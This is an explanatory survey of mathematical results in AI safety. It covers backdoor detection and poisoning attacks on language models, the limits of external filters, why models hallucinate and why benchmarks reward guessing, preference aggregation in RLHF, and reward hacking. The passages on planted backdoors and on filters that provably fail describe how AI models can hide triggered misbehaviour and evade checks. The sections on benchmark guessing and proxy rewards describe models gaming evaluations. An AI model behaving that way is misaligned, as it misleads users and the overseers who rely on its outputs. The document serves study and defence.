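The theorem assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure, and has examples from the same distribution as the attacker's. It doesn't cover a supplier who writes a backdoor into the weights or interferes with training in any other way. Its most demanding assumption is that the defender's examples are already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and it gives no method for finding triggers. If one ordinary input in a million is a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers from ordinary use would take about 10 billion inputs, and someone would have to notice each failure.

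Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of sixteen numbers. The easy rule for which inputs were triggers depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, and the hard rule mixed all sixteen numbers using secret weights. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. The table shows how accurately each side's model followed the rule on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

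| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Under the hard rule, the attackers' models were still 82–87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule. Three poisoning attacks from earlier research gave similar results. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, and in each case the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

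In another experiment, the trigger was an input containing all of k secret strings. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for every k from 1 to 10. Kaneko then used labels from Piccolo instead, a tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The defender needed as many examples as with correct labels for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

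That is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search was easier because the backdoor's exact response was known in advance. A hospital might not know whether to look for overdoses, underdoses or something else. A fixed response also makes it obvious when a backdoor has fired, while a slightly excessive dose might go unnoticed.

### Where safeguards should sit

Many developers filter a model's inputs to block dangerous requests, or its outputs to block dangerous answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, nobody can guarantee that a filter outside the model that uses little computation will stop all harmful content. They conclude that safeguards need access to the model's architecture and weights.

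The theorem shows only that such filters fail for some models, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof are contrived. A filter could still stop most harmful requests to an ordinary chatbot. But they argue that weaknesses that looked contrived in theory have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. The 2026 conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

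A developer could give the filter as much computing power as the model, but would then need a reason to trust the filter. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and others proposed using an AI system that explains the world but pursues no goals as a guardrail for systems that act. They accept that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then still use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a system designed not to act can't replace one that does.

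These results are a reason to build safeguards into the model and its training, and to treat filters as an extra layer. Some backdoors escape detection even when the defender has the weights, but a defender who controls training has more options. Kaneko's theorem limits what an attacker can hide if the hospital trains the program itself and takes only the labels from outsiders, but gives no such protection if the hospital buys finished weights.

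### When correcting is possible but detecting is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares flagging a malicious input (detection) with answering it correctly anyway (mitigation). The model is trained honestly, with no planted backdoor, and the attacker crafts inputs to fool it. The paper proves that the two defences are equivalent for classification, where each input has one correct label. A defender who can correct an answer can also detect an attack, as in the dosing example, where the hospital can see that 90 mg is wrong once it has calculated 31 mg by another route.

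This comparison doesn't work if an input has many good answers. Two doctors can write different but equally good discharge letters for the same patient, so a difference between a model's letter and a freshly written one isn't a sign of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, there is a task of this kind in which a defender can answer malicious inputs correctly but can't detect them. Correcting the answers takes far fewer examples than the original training.

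Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have since revised the paper as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* For classification tasks that are easy enough to learn, they prove that one side always wins if its advantage in computing power is large enough. With a budget of 10¹² operations, for example, there must be either an attack that fools every defender limited to far fewer than a million operations and looks ordinary to all of them, or a defence that withstands every attacker with the same limit. They don't know whether this also holds for tasks with many good answers.

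For those tasks, the revised paper shows that it can help to compute an answer after the input arrives. In one artificial task, a defender trains on about a million examples and can then withstand attackers who have about as many, provided she can draw around a thousand fresh examples once she sees the input. If she has to publish a fixed model in advance, attackers with not many more than a thousand examples can beat her. (These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

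The defender in this proof doesn't use her published model when she computes the fresh answer, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a chatbot that reasons for longer. Experiments have given mixed results on whether longer reasoning protects a model. Wojciech Zaremba and others reported in 2025 that reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more computing time, though some attacks worked by making the model reason less. Another group found that extra computing time could make models easier to attack if the attacker could read their reasoning. In 2022 Francesco Croce and others tested defences that adapt to each input, and found that all of them needed more computation than fixed defences and none worked better.

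## Must a language model make things up?

Language models produce falsehoods even when no attacker has planted a backdoor in them. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that certain models hallucinate at a predictable rate even if all their training data is true.

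Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model can't work out whether this is true from what other people had for lunch. But it can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect mistakes about statements like "572 is less than 120,523".

### The facts a corpus leaves out

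Suppose a source, such as the web, produces documents at random, and each states at most one fact. The corpus is the set of n documents used for training. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that isn't in the corpus.

Alan Turing's method estimates the missing mass as the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once in the corpus. Suppose ten posts report six different lunches: one lunch three times, two lunches twice each, and three lunches once each. If we take out one post at random, there is a 3/10 chance that the other nine don't mention its lunch. The chance that an eleventh post reports a new lunch is nearly the same, so the missing mass is about 30%.

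The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. They group the statements by the probability the model gives them, and compare it with the group's average probability in real text. Miscalibration measures the total mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is then:

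hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − error term

To see why, suppose the missing mass is 30% and the miscalibration is zero. Real text contains facts from outside the corpus 30% of the time, so the model must also produce statements from outside the corpus about 30% of the time. It has no way to distinguish the true statements outside the corpus from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 30% is false.

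For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the error term is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, plus 7/√n for estimating the missing mass. Suppose there are a million lunch posts, half of them report a lunch that appears in no other post, and there are a billion false lunches for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 49% of the time.

Some assumptions favour the model: the source never changes, and its documents are independent and all true. Others are needed to make guessing hard. Falsehoods must far outnumber facts, which rules out true-or-false questions, where a guess is right half the time. The facts must also be regular, meaning that all statements outside the corpus are equally likely to be true, and equally probable on average. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this assumption, because a model can learn the habit.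 A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, but it multiplies the first part of the error term by r.

No bound of this kind can be much higher. If the missing mass is 30%, a model could repeat a random fact from the corpus 70% of the time and make a random unseen statement the other 30%. It would be useless as a language model, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinate at most 30% of the time.

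The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Few titles of books and articles appear only once, because CVs, publishers' pages and reading lists usually repeat them, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that this may come from the models' limited capacity, in which case a different design could fix it.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors in general by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test: is this statement valid? Half of the test statements come from real text, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. We count its answer as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

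error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text exceed the threshold.

Suppose the statements are birthdays of 1,000 people, none of whom appear in the corpus. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model with no information about the birthdays gives all 365,000 statements the same probability, which is just below the threshold, so it rejects every statement and gets half of the test wrong. No statement's probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

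The proof covers two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice the falsehood's share of the test. If it wrongly rejects true statements that make up 20% of real text, and δ is zero, then 20% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. True statements can contribute at most V/E to that 20%, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest is false.

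Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. If statements above the threshold were more common in real text than in the model's text, training could still improve the model's predictions by raising the probabilities of those statements.

The result also covers models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the corpus are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model has to guess those dates, so it hallucinates on about 20% of birthday questions. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, which are counted only to estimate how many are missing. With 100 million training examples, the published error terms lower the guarantee from 20% to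 about 18%, and with 10,000 they are so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often the people who wrote the text didn't know the answer, which has little to do with how often the model lacks it. The bound is also an average over questions distributed like those in training, so it may not match the rate of made-up answers that a chatbot's users see.

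Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to its task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", from the same prompt beginning with "He", which should continue with "his mind". If half the prompts begin with each pronoun, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one.

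### Does more data help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that forces a model to hallucinate in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Every model that hallucinates innovates, since the training data contain no falsehoods. They prove that the converse almost always holds. If there are at most K facts and U unseen statements, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U.

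They also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false share of the new material is at least 1 − K/(δU), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every fact, then with at least 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's new material is false.

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which doesn't assume that unseen statements are equally probable on average, has an error term that grows with the corpus, so it becomes useless for a large one. That left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps innovating. More data can still reduce hallucination, because a calibrated model innovates less when the corpus leaves out fewer facts. Their result becomes much weaker when they restate it in terms of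 missing mass, because they have to divide the missing mass by K + 1.

The theorem defines a fact as any statement that the source could produce, and assumes that no unseen statement is more plausible than another. It therefore doesn't cover useful innovation, such as a model correctly working out a new sum. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. However, their judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about factual errors in modern models.

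### New and valid, but narrow

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved a more optimistic result about a different problem, language generation in the limit. An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. The generator gets no feedback on whether its own outputs are valid. Das and Srivastava explain that E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the language from such examples is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can still reach a point after which all its outputs are new and valid.

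For example, suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown negative number upwards. If the smallest number seen so far is −40, nobody can tell whether −41 is valid. But the generator can always add one to the largest number it has seen, and the result is valid whichever language the adversary picked.

This generator keeps producing new numbers forever and never makes a mistake. It doesn't contradict Das and Srivastava's theorem, because the unseen numbers aren't all equally likely to be valid. The examples show that larger numbers are valid, whereas a thousand people's birthdays don't help predict the next person's.

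The generator achieves its accuracy by being narrow. It never produces −41, even if the language contains every integer. According to Kalai and colleagues, later work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Calibration pushes a model towards breadth, because a calibrated model has to cover unseen facts as often as real text does.

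### Hallucination is not inevitable

These theorems allow a language model to avoid hallucination by giving up calibration, though people often take them to mean that models will always hallucinate. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, quotes Vempala as saying that hallucinations "are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset", a reason that applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

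If a model abstains whenever it hasn't learned a birthday, it outputs "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text, so it is miscalibrated as a predictor of that text. It can still report its confidence accurately, and it needs a good estimate of its chance of being right to determine when to abstain. Miscalibration alone doesn't stop a model from making things up, since a model could also become miscalibrated by inventing more birthdays.

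Looking things up fills some of the gaps. Even a database built only from the training data could help with references, which a network may not store reliably even after training on them many times. But when a search fails or a question has no available answer, the model still has to guess or abstain.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is then a dominant strategy, since any chance of a point is better than none. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below an answer with factual errors.

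Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of getting each of the others right by guessing. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40. Guessing raises its average score to 64 but also adds an average of 36 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) An answer with a chance p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. That is 0.6 points when p is 90%, zero when it is 75%, and −0.6 when it is 60%. In the 100-question test, guessing would lower the average score from 60 to −44.

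Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that the model can adjust to it, and doing this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, a model that guesses when unsure can be better for some purposes, and one that abstains can be better for others. But users rarely state a penalty, so a model that follows stated penalties well might still guess or abstain too often in ordinary use.

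### Evidence from 2026

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in February on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores.

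| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. (With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

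However, stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Newer models still differ widely. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the benchmark divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, not by the total number of questions. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

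Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for mistakes brought no consistent gain. The other approach left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. They compared the selector with a filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true.

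On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and the filter to 20.2%. Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. The selector therefore answered about 26% of all questions correctly, compared with about 16% for the filter, while each gave wrong answers to between 4% and 5%. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions that the selector hadn't trained on, it scored worse than always abstaining, so what it had learned about when to trust the model didn't carry over well enough to be useful.

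Models may also fail to use internal information about whether a question is answerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference predicted fairly well whether a question was answerable, but on average the tendency to answer was still stronger for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

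Nguyen and colleagues traced this decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The earlier components made the model more likely to answer, and the later ones made it less likely to, but often not by enough. A small network trained on these components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. They may be easier to recognise than a question such as when a stranger was born, which has an answer that was missing from the training data.

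## Can people's preferences be turned into one goal that is safe to optimise?

People disagree about how a chatbot should answer when it is unsure. Some want a plain guess, some want a guess with caveats, and others want it to say it doesn't know. Developers commonly settle such questions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

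The scores are usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. An answer that scores 1.1 higher than another has a 75% chance of being preferred. The model makes sense if there is one correct ranking that people report with random errors. If people really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election with people as voters and answers as candidates, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes as a "hidden ballot box".

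### A cycle that scores can't express

Suppose three groups of equal size rank a plain guess (A), a guess with caveats (B) and "I don't know" (C):

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A to answer B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These people can each be consistent even though the majority preference is circular, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores for the three answers can reproduce this cycle. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the best fit gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, however much data is collected.

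If a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score and has plenty of data, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly chosen rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score the model gives the answer, so answers that win more often have higher scores.

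Small changes in the population can therefore have large effects. If Group 1 grows to 34% of people and the others shrink to 33% each, A wins 50.5% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 49.5%. A language model trained hard enough to maximise the resulting scores will choose A nearly every time, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

It is unclear how often real preferences cycle. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how people's preferences vary, that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark for language models. But the voters were measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, not people, and a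 subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle.

### Which of Arrow's conditions apply?

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains this result for AI researchers. The table applies the theorem to reward fitting in the ideal case, where every answer can have any score and people compare all pairs equally often.

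| Condition | Meaning | Does reward fitting meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any set of individual rankings | Yes |
| Consistent ranking | The collective ranking is complete and has no cycles | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Yes |
| Independence | The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two | No |
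| No dictator | No single person's ranking always decides the outcome | Yes |

To see how independence fails, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so A has the higher score. Now add B′, a copy of B with an obvious typo, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against B′, an average of 70%, so B now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

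Near-copies are rare in elections but common among a language model's answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It assumes that people are almost indifferent between near-copies, which excludes cases where a typo makes one copy clearly worse. Someone also has to decide how to measure the similarity between answers.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights to RLHF, and concludes that democratic alignment has fundamental limits. Conitzer and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that a good rule has to give up Arrow's independence condition. Arrow's theorem also doesn't directly cover methods that return a lottery over answers or use information about how strongly people feel.

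### Overruling a unanimous preference

In practice, a reward model can't set each answer's score independently. It calculates scores from features of the answers so that it can also score new ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that, under this restriction, a model can fail to score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the first.

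Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Three quarters of people rank answers by the sum of the two, and the rest want as little detail as possible. They compare three answers: a has detail 2 and warmth 1, b has 1 of each, and c has 0 of each. Opinion splits 75–25 on every pair, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 1.51, 0.76 and 0, which requires a weight of 0.76 on detail and zero on warmth.

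We now add a near-copy of each answer. Answers a′ and b′ have 0.01 less detail than the originals, while c′ has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth than c. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because its total is higher and the minority because it has less detail. But the new comparisons hardly change the weights, so c′ gets a slightly lower score than c. The fit also violates majority consistency, since equal weights on detail and warmth would reproduce the majority's ranking of all six answers.

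Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur for a broad family of fitting methods. Hollender and Kraiczy explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Disagreement limits how far apart the scores can spread. Pairs whose features differ a lot have the most influence on how the fit distributes this limited spread, so c and c′, whose features hardly differ, have little influence.

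More flexible reward models can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer. Their polynomial counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Here too, the model overrules people about two almost identical answers, so the counterexample doesn't show that this can happen when everyone sees a large difference between the answers.

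Thousands of people rarely all prefer the same answer, but a few written principles might all favour it. In constitutional training, an AI system compares answers according to principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If unanimity fails, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic could get the higher reward. They proved that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally common in every direction and always the same size. Developers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to compare, although majority consistency can still fail.

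Ge and colleagues instead propose a new rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining answer that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. In the example, this gives the majority's ranking.

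The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It puts first any answer that most people rank first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes that answer lose. Ranking 1,000 answers means solving up to about 500,000 small optimisation problems, which is feasible. But it also requires knowing which answer most people prefer in every pair, and whether everyone agrees, while real raters compare only a few pairs each. Ge and colleagues did not aim to outperform existing training methods.

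### Should developers choose a voting rule?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose explicitly whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. For example, a jury could rank the answers to each question, and a published voting rule could merge the rankings before training. Or a model could predict how a representative sample of people would vote on each new question. They expect this approach to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to give more accurate feedback on factual questions, because a diverse group misses less.

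One difficulty is that reasonable rules for combining preferences give different results. In one example, 23 people rank three options: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place and one for a second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | A, B, C |
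| Ranked pairs | Use majority votes, and drop the narrowest one if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Raters might also misreport their views. Suppose someone thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, but two others give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 brings it down to 4, closer to what this rater wants. Using the median instead prevents this, since it is 6 either way. But every reasonable rule for picking a winner from three or more options sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

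*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that aggregated preferences are the wrong target, because AI systems have many uses and people's interests conflict. It proposes that each system instead follow norms suited to its role. This works well for the hospital's dosing program, because doses shouldn't be set by popular vote. For a general chatbot, though, people also disagree about the norms, so someone still has to decide how to combine their views.

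### Making answers compete

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. This model can therefore represent a cycle. The paper then defines a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an answer, or a lottery over answers, and try to get the one more people prefer. The goal of training is to find the Nash equilibrium, a lottery that wins at least half the time on average against any answer or lottery the opponent picks.

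We can solve this game for the three equal groups. Suppose a player picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who always picks A, the player wins as much with C as they lose with B, so c must be at least b for the player to break even on average. Similarly, a must be at least c against B, and b must be at least a against C. All three conditions hold only if each probability is 1/3.

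When Group 1 grows to 34%, the equilibrium moves slightly, to 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C, while reward-based training switches entirely to A. In the example with the typo, A beats both rivals 60–40, so the equilibrium is to always answer A, with or without B′. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect this method's result, but near-copies can.

A lottery is a reasonable way to handle questions of taste, but it would be a poor way to choose a drug dose. It also doesn't remove the disagreement, since two thirds of people would still prefer some other answer to the one they get.

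If each player always switches to the best reply, they cycle from A to C to B and back to A without ever reaching the equilibrium. With standard learning methods, the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, but *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that storing a mixture of all past models is impractical. Munos and colleagues instead make the model compete against a blend of itself and the original model, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty makes each cycle smaller than the last, so the latest version converges and developers can discard the earlier ones.

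*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that with a similar method, the gap after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which the gap shrinks by a constant factor at each step. These results are for the game with the penalty, whose equilibrium stays closer to the original model. The basic proofs also assume that training can adjust each of the model's probabilities separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

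Pairwise comparisons also take a lot of computation. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic growth prohibitive for earlier pairwise models. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) makes the comparisons anyway, to find the equilibrium among a set of sampled answers each time someone asks a question.

### What comparisons hide

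Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse this can make the resulting model. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

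Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, and β measures how strongly utilities affect choices. With β = 10, someone whose utilities for two answers are 1 and 0 nearly always picks the better one, but someone whose utilities differ by 0.01 picks the better one only 52.5% of the time.

Suppose 4.8% of people assign a utility of 1 to answer *a* and 0 to every other answer. The rest assign 0 to *a* and 0.01 to every other answer. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which answer is *a*. But the average utility of *a* is about 0.048, five times that of any other answer. When there are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always choose a different one.

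Gölz and colleagues proved these bounds on distortion for large β:

| Method | No limit on how far the model can move | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training (RLHF) | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning achieves the best possible bound because, at least half the time, people prefer its answers to those of the model with the highest average utility. If people choose as assumed, this implies that Nash learning's average utility is at least about 2/β of the maximum.

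Reward-based training does much worse in some cases when there is a limit on how far it can change the original model. Suppose β = 10, and nearly everyone assigns utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1 to answers a, b and c. The exceptions are two people in 10,000, who assign 1 to b and 0 to the others. If c appears in comparisons 50,000 times as often as a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's preferences put b slightly ahead. If the original model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that, training has to choose between a and b. It picks b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average utility is about 0.1.

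This example is contrived, and Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such large losses can occur when the compared answers come from the original model. Their guarantee for Nash learning also assumes that training finds the equilibrium and that β is the same for everyone. Asking each person for more information may be an easier improvement. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how opinions are distributed in the population, but one is not. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

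### When the goal is slightly wrong

Even a reward model that combines opinions well only approximates what people want. Training favours whatever this proxy scores highly, even when the score is wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is certain to be harmless. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy ranks some policy, or way of behaving, above another and the true reward ranks the two the other way round.

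Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per room, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns one point under each reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns two points under the true reward and none under the proxy. Optimising the proxy could therefore make the robot switch from the better policy to the worse one.

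A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom looks safer. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy never reverses the true order of two policies, because any two policies it scores differently are at least one point apart, and the missing kitchen is worth only one point. But the order can reverse if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic gets one point from each reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic half the time, gets on average 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

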